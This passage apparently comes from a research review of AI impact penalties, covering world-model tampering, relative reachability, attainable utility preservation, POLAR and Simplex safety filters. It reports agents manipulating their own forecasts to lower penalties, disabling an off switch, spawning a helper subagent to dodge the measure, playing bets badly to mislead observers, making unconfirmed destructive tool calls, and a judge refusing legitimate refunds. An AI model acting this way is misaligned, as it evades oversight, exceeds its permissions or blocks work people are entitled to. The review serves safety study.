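Armstrong and Levinstein want designers to build the first kind of agent. They ask for an abstract definition of P′ and warn against defining it as "the output of that box over there", because the AI or someone else could physically alter the box. Even with an abstract definition, if the software that prepares the inputs for P′ does some of the estimating, the agent might change R by changing how that software prepares them. They aren't fully reassured by the counterargument that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its future versions were at least as committed.

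Armstrong and Levinstein have a broader worry about the form of R. A utility function gives a value to each way the world could turn out. R compares two sets of probabilities, so its value also depends on the agent's beliefs. They expect an agent to try to change any goal that isn't a utility function if it can.

Naiff and Goel compare this kind of tampering with wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. They think the incentive to tamper with a world model is stronger. Wireheading gives the agent a good signal whatever happens in the world, while making its world model forecast a low impact removes a restraint on the agent's actual task. Plan D therefore ends with more free disk space in the real world as well as a better score.

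The agent needn't plan any of this. If designers train a network on its score U, and the same network computes R, then training favours any adjustment that lowers R, including one that changes the forecast but not the plan. Designers could guard against this by training the forecasts only on whether they come true. This helps with forecasts of what the agent's actions will do, but less with the other half of R, the forecast of what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, because that forecast can be checked only when the agent does nothing. An agent with an excellent forecasting record could therefore still overestimate how likely the archive was to fail anyway.

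Naiff and Goel worry that even honest learning will cause an agent's notion of impact to drift away from people's as the agent refines its world model. They compare this to a person who loses their religious faith and no longer regards private blasphemy as a grave act. The person's picture of the world no longer contains the thing that the act affected. Similarly, a designer might define a variable such as "the billing run succeeds" when the agent's model contains one billing program. If the agent later replaces that program in its model with thousands of processes, something has to translate the variable into the new model's terms, and a bad translation could leave a failed run out of R.

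Naiff and Goel suggest using people's ratings to teach an agent the notion of impact after it has a world model, without changing that model. They also warn that the agent might learn to exploit errors in what it was taught. When they wrote, they found hardly any work on tampering or refinement in connection with impact penalties, and they considered both as important as the choice of baseline and measure.

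### Limiting what the agent can predict or see

If better forecasts give an agent more ways to cause trouble, a designer might try to limit its forecasting. Victoria Krakovna, who also designs impact measures, explained in 2019 why this is a dilemma.

Almost any action, like the election breakfast, can have large effects that are hard to predict, and people don't hold each other responsible for those. But an agent that isn't penalized for them has a reason to cause them deliberately. The easiest solution Krakovna could see was to restrict the agent's ability to model the effects of its actions, which she acknowledged would obviously make it less useful.

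Letting the agent score its own impact removes part of the problem, provided that "predictable" means predictable by the agent. If designers instead exempt effects that a person couldn't have predicted, the loophole remains. They might do this to keep heavy penalties from making a far-sighted agent do nothing.

Krakovna gave higher priority to the concern that, in the real world, an impact measure may respond mostly to things nobody cares about, such as heat, air currents and the positions of molecules. An agent that can't perceive molecules avoids this because it treats every arrangement of them as the same state, much as people do. But people also can't perceive some poisonous gases, so an agent with human-level senses might fill a room with one and compute an impact of zero. She concluded that designers may not want to limit an agent's perception in this way.

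Either limit preserves parity between the agent and the judge, because they are one system and lose the same information. But the penalty still works less well. Self-scoring was attractive because the agent knows about the billing program, and an agent that designers have kept from learning such things is no better a judge than the one-step judge was.

### Whether a capable agent must contain a world model

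Armstrong and Levinstein assume that the agent has a module P′ to compute with, but many agents have no such module. Designers train a "model-free" agent to choose actions directly, without a part that forecasts the results. Such an agent seems to have no world model that could compute the penalty.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent which handles enough goals has the forecasts in it anyway. They describe the world as a set of states. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with some probability P, and a world model is a set of estimates of all these probabilities with bounded error. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success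 is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer can then work out an estimate P̂ of each probability from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The bound shrinks as the agent copes with deeper goals or fails less often.

The proof infers probabilities from a series of choices that work like bets. Suppose that restarting a stuck program fixes it 30% of the time. An observer gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways: over 20 restarts, the program recovers at most k times, or it recovers more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one side. A perfect agent chooses "more than k" when k is 5, because the chance of more than 5 recoveries is about 58%, and switches to "at most k" when k is 6, because the chance of more than 6 is about 39%. The observer can infer the 30% from the switch at 6 out of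 20. This requires seeing only the agent's choices, so the method would work even if the agent's owner kept its network private.

The theorem supports self-scoring in one respect, since it implies that any agent trained to handle long and varied goals must also acquire a good deal of predictive knowledge. But several of its conditions limit what it implies about impact.

The proof assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. That assumption fails if the agent can delete the only copy of a database, so the theorem doesn't cover the irreversible effects that an impact penalty most needs to catch.

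The theorem also allows an agent to miss rare effects. For an agent with δ = 0.1 that can handle goals of depth 101, the bound allows an error of about 1.5 percentage points on a side effect with a true probability of 1%, so the agent could treat the side effect as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. Guaranteeing an error below 1 percentage point requires a depth of more than 220, and reducing it to a tenth of a point requires about 22,000. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited horizon, need not learn every low-probability transition.

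The theorem also covers only the states in its description of the world, and it assumes an agent that can pursue goals about any of them. An agent with a narrower job can have a narrower model. For example, an agent whose goals concern only disk space can do its job without modelling billing. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a world model as capturing selected properties relevant to its purpose, without reproducing every detail of reality.

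Richens and colleagues prove that it may be impossible to learn anything about the environment's transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that cares only about the next step. They prove this by constructing such an agent that is optimal for every goal it must achieve immediately.

They also tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, and agents given longer records became better at deep goals. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on the strict condition about failure rates, at least in a world that small.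 The test doesn't show whether the same is true of a company's server, which has far more states than anyone could list.

The original theorem applies only to agents that see the full state of the world and never act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both requirements, provided that δ is below one half. An agent that tosses a coin on every either-or goal can have a δ of one half, and an observer learns nothing from its choices. For agents that don't randomise, a further result in the paper requires far fewer goals, each a choice between two sequences.

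Cifuentes discusses an odd result of his extension: the theorem holds even in a world where every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the real states, and after the opening bet the agent's best strategy is to move mostly at random until the right things happen. It can therefore achieve a goal without knowing it. An agent's choices could reflect the right odds of a failed billing run even if the agent couldn't recognise a failed run when one happened. Cifuentes adds that the result might not hold if the agent were penalised for taking too long.

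Richens and colleagues prove that a policy encodes a world model, but they note that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, or settle what the agent knows in any deeper sense. This matters for self-scoring, where the agent has to supply R. If the agent's knowledge of billing is spread through its policy, a designer who asks it for an impact score may get a number that isn't based on that knowledge.

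The designer could instead extract the model from the agent's choices and compute R from the result. Richens and colleagues present extraction as a possible answer to a problem close to the parity claim, that agents may come to operate in environments their supervisors don't understand. The extracted model gets more accurate as the agent gets more capable, which is when supervisors need it most. They also describe a variant for an agent that acts well by its own beliefs, whether or not the beliefs are true. The same procedure then recovers the beliefs, mistakes included, and in principle it could have exposed a wrong guess about the scope of a deletion. Both versions assume that the agent tries to achieve whatever goal the observer sets. An agent that played some of the bets badly on purpose would mislead the observer. (Other methods try to read out what a model knows from its internal workings.)

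### Whether language-model agents act on what their tools do

An agent that scores its own impact has to know what its actions do, and that knowledge has to affect its choices. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) tested something close to this in small language models that use software tools.

EffectWorld is a simulated office with 18 tools for contacts, a calendar, email and tasks. Each tool has a label for its effect. A "pure" tool only computes something, a "read" tool looks at data, a "write" tool makes a change that someone can correct later, and a "destructive" tool takes an action that nobody can undo, such as deleting an event or sending an email. By default the model sees a tool's name, description and parameters but not its label. Its instructions require it to get confirmation before any irreversible action. A program then replays the model's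 actions against the labels and counts the violations, so no person or second model has to judge them.

Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, made 94 destructive calls without confirmation in 498 tasks. It asked before about two thirds of deletions but rarely before sending an email, and in 10% of tasks it changed something unrelated to the request. After Kovalenko and Redchych trained it on correct examples, the violations disappeared on new tasks with the same tools.

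They next tested the models in an online shop with 17 tools that had not appeared in training. The original model made 7 unconfirmed destructive calls in 547 tasks, while two trained versions made 24 and 37. In purchase tasks, the trained versions paid without asking in 13 to 19 of 28 cases. The original model usually asked before paying, so it had some grasp of what placing an order does. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that training had tied asking for confirmation to the names of the office tools, so the trained versions asked much less often when the names changed.

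They tried to fix this by writing each tool's effect into its description and renaming the office tools in a third of the office training examples. Unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop fell from 24 to 19, which was not a statistically significant drop, and the share of purchases that followed a confirmation rose from 32% to 50%. Telling a model what a tool does creates close to the best possible conditions for self-scoring, because the model no longer has to predict the effect, but in this experiment it changed the model's behaviour only a little.

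Other errors were unrelated to the type of tool. When two calendar events had the same title and differed only by date, one trained version deleted the wrong event in 12 of 29 cases. When two contacts shared a first name, it never checked with the user which one to invite, and it invited the wrong person to a meeting in 22 of 45 tasks. The model could make these mistakes even if it correctly predicted what deleting or inviting does.

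The experiment is indirect evidence about self-scoring. Kovalenko and Redchych measured the models' actions without asking them to forecast anything, and no model had an impact penalty in its objective. The models were small by current standards, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop also rose after training in three other models, from 1 to 45, from 2 to 6 and from 2 to 39, although at least one of these models had seldom called any tool before training and so had had little chance to misuse one.

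Kovalenko and Redchych cite some research on larger models or agents in fuller settings. In ClawsBench (2026), a test with simulated email, calendar and document services, agents took unsafe actions in 7% to 33% of runs even when they had full supporting software. Li (2026) studied frontier agents that had sent a change to an outside system and either didn't yet know whether it had gone through or had their request delivered twice. The agents repeated the change in 56% to 74% of such episodes. Uncertainty about the state of the world is enough to cause this error, even in an agent that understands the tool. A label that lets the receiving system detect a repeated request cut the rate of repeats from 28% to 4%, and it doesn't depend on the agent's forecasts.

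## Scoring lost options instead of forecasting outcomes

Some facts about an action are easier to know than its consequences. A judge who has never heard of the billing run may still know that nobody can restore the archive once it is gone. This suggests another reply to the parity claim, that a judge who can tell which options an action destroys doesn't have to forecast what anyone would have done with them. Irreversibility then serves as a conservative proxy for impact, one that is easy to compute and that designers intend to err towards caution.

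In the disk-space example, suppose the judge assigns an impact of 1 to deleting temporary files and an impact of 6 to deleting anything that nobody can restore. With μ = 1, plan A (delete temporary files) scores 6 − 1 = 5 and plan B (delete the archive that billing needs) scores 9 − 6 = 3, so the agent chooses A. The judge's estimate of 6 is lower than plan B's true impact of 8, but the agent would have chosen A with any estimate above 4.

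A cautious judge that knows less does worse. If it can't tell which deletions are permanent and gives both plans a 6 to be safe, the harmful plan B beats plan A by 3 to 0. As with the one-step judge, no value of μ makes the agent choose A, though any μ above 1.5 stops both plans. A cautious judge therefore protects the archive only if it can tell the plans apart or its penalty is large enough to stop both.

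### Relative reachability

The simplest way to score irreversibility is to check whether the agent can still return to the baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that a penalty based on this check reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. If the agent has to break one vase for its task, it gets no larger penalty for breaking a hundred.

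Their alternative counts how much harder it has become to reach every possible state. Write reach(x, y) for how easily the agent can get from state x to state y:

reach(x, y) = max_π E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps the journey takes under policy π, and γ is a discount of at most 1 that makes long journeys count for less. With γ = 1, reach(x, y) is simply the best available chance of ever arriving. If s is the state after the action, s′ is the baseline state and |S| is the number of states, the penalty before weighting is

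d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_z max(reach(s′, z) − reach(s, z), 0).

In words, it is the average loss of reachability over all states z, with gains counted as zero.

In a small example, the server's state depends only on whether the temporary files exist and whether the archive exists, so there are four possible states. Anyone can delete either item in one step, and a program can recreate the temporary files in one step, but nobody can restore the archive. With γ = 1, the agent can reach all four states whether it does nothing or carries out plan A, so plan A's penalty is 0. After plan B it can reach only the two states without the archive, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. With γ = 0.9, plan A gets a small penalty because recreating the files takes time. The penalties are then 0.0475 for plan A and 0.475 for plan B.

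With a weight of 12 and γ = 1, plan A scores 6 and plan B scores 9 − 6 = 3. This calculation doesn't include the billing program.

The calculation also fails to distinguish plan B from plan C, which deletes a different archive that nothing reads. With two archives there are eight states, and deleting either archive cuts the agent off from four of them, so both plans get 0.5. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states by how much people value being able to reach them, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. These weights could distinguish the two archives, but only if whoever supplies them knows what the archives are for.

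Krakovna and colleagues tested the measure in gridworlds, simulated worlds of a few squares. In one, the agent has to push a box out of its way. The short route permanently wedges the box in a corner, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. The simple penalty failed with every baseline, because neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting arrangement. With relative reachability, the agent took the longer route.

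Two other gridworlds tested the choice of baseline. In the first, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry person, and an agent scored by relative reachability against the starting state took the dish off the belt to stop the person eating it. In the second, the agent's task is to rescue a vase from a belt. Some agents scored against a world in which they had never acted collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, where it broke. Relative reachability avoided both behaviours when the baseline was the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its latest action.

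These results somewhat overstate how well the penalty would work in practice. The experimenters tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that performed best on a hidden measure that included safety. Someone choosing a weight for a company's server would have no such measure.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner's attainable utility preservation scores changes in the agent's ability to pursue n auxiliary goals, which the designer supplies. For each one, Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect for goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal alone. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, define an objective which, with u for the task reward and μ for the weight, is

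U(s, a) = u(s, a) − (μ/n) Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

where ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The auxiliary goals don't have to include what people actually want. The hope is that an agent which keeps its ability to do many different things will also keep its ability to do the right one, so that people can correct its task later.

The following values for the disk-space example are invented.

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
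|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions from the first archive | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Install a large program | 2 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Keep the website running | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Average change | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Score at μ = 1 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 6.3 |

Plan A beats plan B by 5 to 3, and plan C, the best plan, beats both. But plan C wins only because the designer happened to include a goal that needs the first archive and none that needs the second. If the designer adds a fourth goal of answering questions from the second archive, plan A wins with 5.25, and plans B and C both score 4.5. A longer, more balanced list of goals makes the measure more cautious and worse at distinguishing the useful deletion from the harmful one.

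Of the 18 points of change under plan B, 8 come from the extra disk space, which the company asked for. The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, whereas relative reachability, as defined above, ignores gains. This difference mattered when Krakovna and colleagues gave an agent the option of disabling its off switch and used a world in which it did nothing as the baseline. The agent disabled the switch when either measure penalised only losses, but not when it penalised any difference. They note that penalising gains can also get in the way of changes that people want.

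### The predictions that remain

Neither measure requires a forecast of the billing run, but both include other forecasts. For example, the 0 in the table is a prediction that an agent without the archive will never be able to answer the questions.

An agent can learn such values from experience without a model that simulates the world. In the gridworlds, the agent started by assuming that no state leads to any other, then built its table of reachability from the moves it had made. If the agent has never discovered an option, that option's reachability in the table is zero both with and without the action, so the agent incurs no penalty for destroying it. An agent also can't learn that archives are irreplaceable by deleting a few on a live server, so it has to get that knowledge from a simulator, documentation or a person.

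Comparing an action with doing nothing also requires a prediction. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model of what would follow from inaction. Turner and colleagues needed no separate model, because the network that estimates Q_i assigns a value to doing nothing as it does to any other action. They acknowledge that some environments have no do-nothing action.

Scoring lost options lets a judge penalise some delayed effects before they happen. Under plan B, the billing run may not fail for months, but the archive is gone at once, so the judge can penalise the plan without looking ahead. That doesn't work for a plan E, in which the agent changes a retention setting and a nightly job deletes the archive a week later. Immediately after the change, the archive still exists and the agent can still protect it. To penalise plan E at that point, the judge has to predict what would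 happen if the agent did nothing further, which requires a model that includes the nightly job.

Even these inaction rollouts miss some delayed effects. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that must leave the house to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A rollout from the moment it opens the door predicts the broken vase, so the agent is penalized for opening it. But the agent has to open the door to do its task, and the penalty is the same whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase would break by default, so the agent has no reason to close the door.

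They instead compare the agent's situation with a world where it followed the default course from the beginning. In that world the door stays shut and the vase survives, so the agent has an incentive to close the door. They use this comparison in a reward for being able to complete possible future tasks, which counts a task only if the agent could also have completed it by following the default course. They prove that in deterministic environments the method gives the agent no incentive to interfere with events such as someone eating the sushi. In such environments it creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

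So the judge still has to predict, but about fewer things. To catch plan E, it must know about the nightly job but not about billing. The judge is at a disadvantage here if the agent knows more about what deletes the company's archives, but not if the agent only knows more about how the company uses them.

### The SafeLife experiments

Researchers first tried both measures in worlds small enough to list every state. Krakovna and colleagues computed reachability between all pairs of states and recognised that this was impractical in anything larger than a gridworld. A server with 40 files, each either present or deleted, has about a trillion states and 10²⁴ pairs of states.

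In 2020, Turner and colleagues tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a much larger test world. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many living neighbours it has. An agent moves through the grid and can create or destroy cells. It earns reward for building grey patterns in marked areas or for removing red cells. The grid also contains green patterns, which don't affect the reward. The experimenters measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of a run with where they would have been without the agent.

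The auxiliary goal in these experiments was close to meaningless. An agent acted at random for 100,000 steps, and the experimenters used the screens it saw to train an encoder, a network that compresses each screen into a single number. That number became the auxiliary reward. They then trained a second network for a million steps to estimate how much of this reward an agent could obtain from any position. Finally, they froze that network and trained the working agent for 3.9 million steps on its task reward minus the penalty, gradually raising the penalty's weight from 0.001 to 0.1.

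They compared the result with an agent that used the same learning algorithm and no penalty.

| Task | Reward, compared with no penalty | Side effects, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | somewhat higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% |

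Nobody had given the judge information about green cells, but the penalty still protected many of them. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern lowers the achievable reward for a wide range of goals, so that measuring this reward for almost any single goal can reveal the damage. If they are right, a judge can detect damage without knowing what the damaged thing is for, which is the strongest evidence in this line of work that a judge doesn't need to predict everything as well as the agent does.

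The quality of the prediction still mattered. When the experimenters compressed the screens into more than one number, the auxiliary goals became harder to learn and side effects generally increased. Using four or eight auxiliary goals instead of one also gave poor results, which surprised them because more goals had helped in the earlier gridworlds. Side effects also tended to increase when the agent trained on more levels, although every version of the penalty they tried still led to fewer side effects than no penalty. On the easiest building task, the standard version had just over half the unpenalised agent's side effects in these runs, compared with 28% in the main experiment.

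A much cruder method penalised every cell that differed from its starting value. It did better on side effects in two of the three static building and removal tasks, because the green cells there don't change by themselves, but it earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned nothing.

The weight was as delicate as Armstrong and Levinstein had feared. At 0.5 the agent became more conservative, and at higher values it stopped moving altogether. The agents in the main comparison also trained and ran on the same eight levels, so those figures don't measure how the penalty would transfer to a new one. And the frozen judge faced small networks learning a game, not a capable planner looking for its errors. (Quantilizers, which choose at random among the better plans instead of taking the best one, are one way to put less pressure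 on such a judge.)

### Learning reversibility from the order of events

Later research looked for easier ways to learn which actions are reversible. Learning this seems to require a model of the world. Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* explains that judging whether an action is reversible takes a working knowledge of the environment's physics, which agents normally don't have.

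People can often recognise an irreversible change without a forecast. Shown a photograph of a whole vase and another of its fragments, anyone knows which came first. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) used this asymmetry to detect disruptions that an agent causes. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) turned it into the simple training task of putting two random moments from a record of past behaviour in chronological order. If two kinds of event always occur in the same order, the sequence of actions between them is probably irreversible.

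The server's history would supply such a record. Because programs keep recreating the temporary files, they are sometimes present in the earlier snapshot and missing in the later one, and sometimes the reverse. A network trained to order the snapshots can't use those files to do better than chance, so it would rate their deletion as reversible. If every snapshot with an old archive comes before every snapshot without it, the network learns the order with near certainty and would rate the archive's deletion as irreversible. The network doesn't have to predict the server's next state, and nobody has to label the examples.

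The method measures what has happened in the record, which may differ from what could happen. If administrators could restore a deleted archive but never do, the record looks the same as if they couldn't, and the judge raises a false alarm. A log file that only grows also reveals the exact order of the snapshots, although its growth bothers nobody. Missing examples are more dangerous. If no one in the record has ever deleted a storage volume together with its backups, the method can't learn that the deletion is permanent, so it would not have warned anyone at PocketOS.

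*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method on other grounds. The method compares moments within a fixed window of time, so it can miss an action that someone can reverse only by a long route. It also uses a single threshold for deciding which actions are too irreversible, even though one threshold doesn't suit every situation. *Learning to Undo* instead keeps a running estimate of how often the agent has returned to an earlier state within a chosen number of steps, and adds a mechanism that rolls back missteps during training. Rolling back works in a simulator that can return to a saved state, but it can't undo a sent email.

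### Blocking tool calls that are hard to undo

For agents that act by calling software tools, people can simply write down which calls they can undo. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a judge on this principle. For every tool that changes something, a person records one of five relations:

- another tool reverses it exactly;
- it can be reversed while some stated condition holds;
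- another tool compensates for it at a loss, such as a cancellation fee;
- it uses something up for good;
- it has an effect outside the system.

Each relation gives a score between 0 and 1, and the last two always give 0. For compensation, the score is the person's confidence in the entry multiplied by the share of value that survives, so a confidence of 0.9 and a 10% loss give 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A sequence of calls gets the score of its least reversible step. If POLAR finds no complete way back, or the score is below 0.80, it blocks the call.

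The judge looks up the relations and checks their conditions against the current records, without simulating the state that would follow. When it refuses a plan, it can point to the step that can't be undone, so a person can verify the refusal without making a forecast. On the server, it would permit plan A, because a program recreates temporary files, and refuse plan B.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, using six small to medium-sized language models. They scored how well the agents completed their tasks, and POLAR raised the average score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. On a scale from 0 to 1, four of the weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 on airline tasks. The two strongest models' scores fell on airline tasks, and fell by 0.21 and 0.24 on shop tasks.

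This may be because, in the shop, POLAR mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers are often entitled to ask for. It refused 150 returns attempted by one model alone. The rules count a refund as irreversible because it sends money out of the system, but issuing the refund may be the whole task.

The gains for weaker models may have little to do with reversibility. Kang and colleagues also tested one of these models with the airline judge restricted to exact inverses. The airline's rules contain none, so this version refused nearly every call that would have changed anything. It raised the model's score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full judge. If an agent often makes wrong changes, refusing almost all changes can raise its score. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown POLAR to be better than a simple blocker. Nobody labelled the refused calls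 as harmful or harmless, so the scores don't measure how much harm the judge prevented.

The written relations also contain predictions, which the person who wrote them made in advance. If that person overlooks an outside effect and records only that a call has an inverse, POLAR will let the call through. This mistake is easy to make with email. Kovalenko and Redchych observe that sending an email only adds a message to the mailbox, but the recipients have read it. A judge that tracks only the mailbox could conclude that deleting the message undoes the sending. Many tools already come with labels for this purpose, but Kovalenko and Redchych cite a 2026 census of 98,291 tools in which Trofimov and Novikov found the labels too coarse to show what a call does to the outside world.

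### What false alarms cost

POLAR's refusals in the shop resemble the rejection of plan C in the disk-space example. A judge that gives every permanent deletion a 6 scores plan C at 3, so the agent deletes temporary files instead. Christiano's learner, which treats any big change as possibly important, would make the same choice.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common each case is. When the judge stops a plan like B and the agent falls back on plan A, the true score rises from 1 to 5, a gain of 4. When it stops a plan like C, the true score falls from 8 to 5, a loss of 3. If a proportion p of archive deletions are harmful, blocking them all pays when

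4p > 3(1 − p),

or when p is above 43%. That is a high bar for ordinary files. But if the failed billing run were ten times as bad, with an impact of 80, stopping a plan like B would gain 76, and blocking every deletion would pay once 4% of them were harmful. Crude caution therefore makes sense for rare, severe harms and is expensive for frequent, mild ones. The sum leaves out the possibility that people will switch off a judge that keeps stopping useful work.

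In 2019, the AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah thought it was hard for an impact measure to be objective (independent of human values), prevent every catastrophe, and still leave the agent able to do useful work. He expected a strong trade-off between the first two aims and usefulness, and complained that work on impact measures had mostly not dealt with it.

A measure that counts only lost states, without using any information about human values, gives plans B and C the same score. A rule based on that score must either block both plans, which is safe but wastes disk space, or allow both, which is useful but breaks the billing run. To block B and allow C, the measure has to give one archive more weight than the other.

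However, a judge can make that distinction without knowing much about values. It can see from an access log that a program opens one archive every quarter and that nothing has opened the other for years. It could then penalise the loss of files that other programs use, without any opinion about whether bills matter. It would sometimes be wrong, since people may keep an unread archive for legal reasons, but it would raise far fewer false alarms. Shah described what he expected without proving it, and the trade-off is probably less severe where use leaves records. There, the judge needs better information about the files, which it can collect without forecasting as well as the agent does.

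### Power that the measure does not count

False alarms err on the side of safety, but Stuart Armstrong described a construction in which a measure based on the agent's abilities gives too low a penalty. The agent builds a subagent, a second agent that pursues the first agent's task. The subagent can become very powerful, but attainable utility preservation measures only what the original agent could achieve. The penalty therefore stays low as long as the original agent's abilities remain what they would have been if it had done nothing.

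On the server, the agent could start a helper program with administrator rights. If the helper carried out every instruction, the agent would gain abilities such as installing large programs, and the formula would penalise the gain. So the agent writes the helper to free disk space, reject all other requests, and leave intact whatever the agent could do before. The agent's values for the three auxiliary goals in the earlier table then stay at 10, 2 and 8, as if it had done nothing. The penalty is 0, even though a program with control of the server is now working on the agent's task.

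This works only if the agent gives up control of the helper, and the agent may be penalised at any step when it could still have used the helper for other goals. A measure that penalises only losses doesn't impose even that penalty. Under relative reachability as defined above, an obedient helper with administrator rights makes more states reachable and no state less reachable, so its penalty is also zero.

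A perfect predictor would also compute 0, because the agent's own abilities are unchanged, so more accurate forecasts would not close this gap. A designer could instead add the helper's abilities to the agent's before comparing them with the baseline. That requires a rule for which programs count as part of the agent, and the rule would have to distinguish such a helper from an ordinary backup job that the agent also started.

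## Restricting what the agent can affect or plan for

The agent that started a helper program could give it administrator rights only because the agent had those rights itself. If the company had withheld them, nobody would have needed to score the plan. Another reply to the parity claim, then, is that the judge may need much less foresight than the agent if designers limit in advance what the agent can affect or how far ahead it plans.

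### Stopping a car before it reaches a wall

Control engineers often put a safety filter between a planner and the machine it drives. The filter passes the planner's commands to the machine until the machine gets close to a state from which it might be unable to avoid danger, and then the filter takes over.

Suppose a car is travelling towards a wall at 10 m/s, and its brakes can slow it at 5 m/s². The filter takes 0.5 s to react, and during that time the planner might accelerate at up to 2 m/s². In the worst case:

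- the car covers 10 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 5.25 m before it starts to brake;
- its speed by then is 10 + 2 × 0.5 = 11 m/s;
- it needs another 11² / (2 × 5) = 12.1 m to stop.

The filter therefore has to act when the wall is still 17.35 m away. This calculation uses the limits of the engine and brakes and doesn't predict what the planner will do. The distance is the same whether the planner is a learner driver or a system that predicts traffic better than any engineer, and whether it is trying to park or to hit the wall.

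The filter is safe because it assumes the worst case. If it assumed that the planner would hold a steady speed, it wouldn't intervene until the wall was 15 m away. A planner that accelerated during the reaction time would then hit the wall at almost 5 m/s. But assuming the worst case also makes the filter override planners that would have stopped in time on their own, such as one that would have braked 12 m from the wall.

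In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) distinguish states that break no rule from states that are safe. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time. A state is safe only if some available control can keep the machine within the rules from then on. Ignoring reaction time, a car at speed v and distance d from the wall is safe if v² ≤ 2bd, where b is its braking rate, whoever is driving. They conclude that a filter that enforces such a condition doesn't get harder to verify as the planner grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to verify it again when the planner changes.

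One of their examples is a student pilot who passed out in May 2016 while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system didn't need to detect that the pilot was unconscious. Another example is the Robotarium, a laboratory where outside users run their own code on a group of robots. Checking all that code in advance would be too difficult, so the operators treat it as a black box and filter its commands to prevent collisions.

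### The Simplex architecture

The established design for such filters is the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about 20 years earlier. An unverified advanced controller normally runs the machine, and a decision module switches to a simpler, verified baseline controller when necessary.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to choose the switching point. Engineers work out the recoverable states, from which the baseline controller can always keep the machine out of danger. They then shrink that set by a margin based on how fast the machine's state can change and how long the decision module waits between checks. In the car example, the baseline controller brakes fully. At 10 m/s, the car is recoverable if it is at least 10 m from the wall, and the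 margin adds 7.35 m to that distance.

The baseline controller can be much less capable than the advanced one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which applies Simplex to machines that rely on large general-purpose AI models, requires only that the baseline controller be a simple, verified way of maintaining or recovering safety. It doesn't have to drive a car to its destination, for example, but it needs a fallback that suits the situation, since doing nothing isn't always safe.

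The filter still has to forecast where its own fallback would lead. When engineers can't list all the safe states in advance, the filter can simulate the fallback from the current state and check that it ends in a safe one, such as a car at rest or an aircraft circling. Hobbs and colleagues warn that these simulations may become less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer.

In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) check safety while the system runs instead of proving in advance that the baseline controller is safe. They prove that their architecture is safe without using any information about how either controller works internally. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

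### What the guarantee needs

The filter must know the car's state, the physical limits of its engine and brakes, and which states are dangerous. If the road is wet and the brakes can slow the car at only 3 m/s², a filter that acts 17.35 m from the wall can let the car hit it at about 7 m/s. Engineers can allow for wet roads, but the filter then has to act at 25.4 m even when the road is dry.

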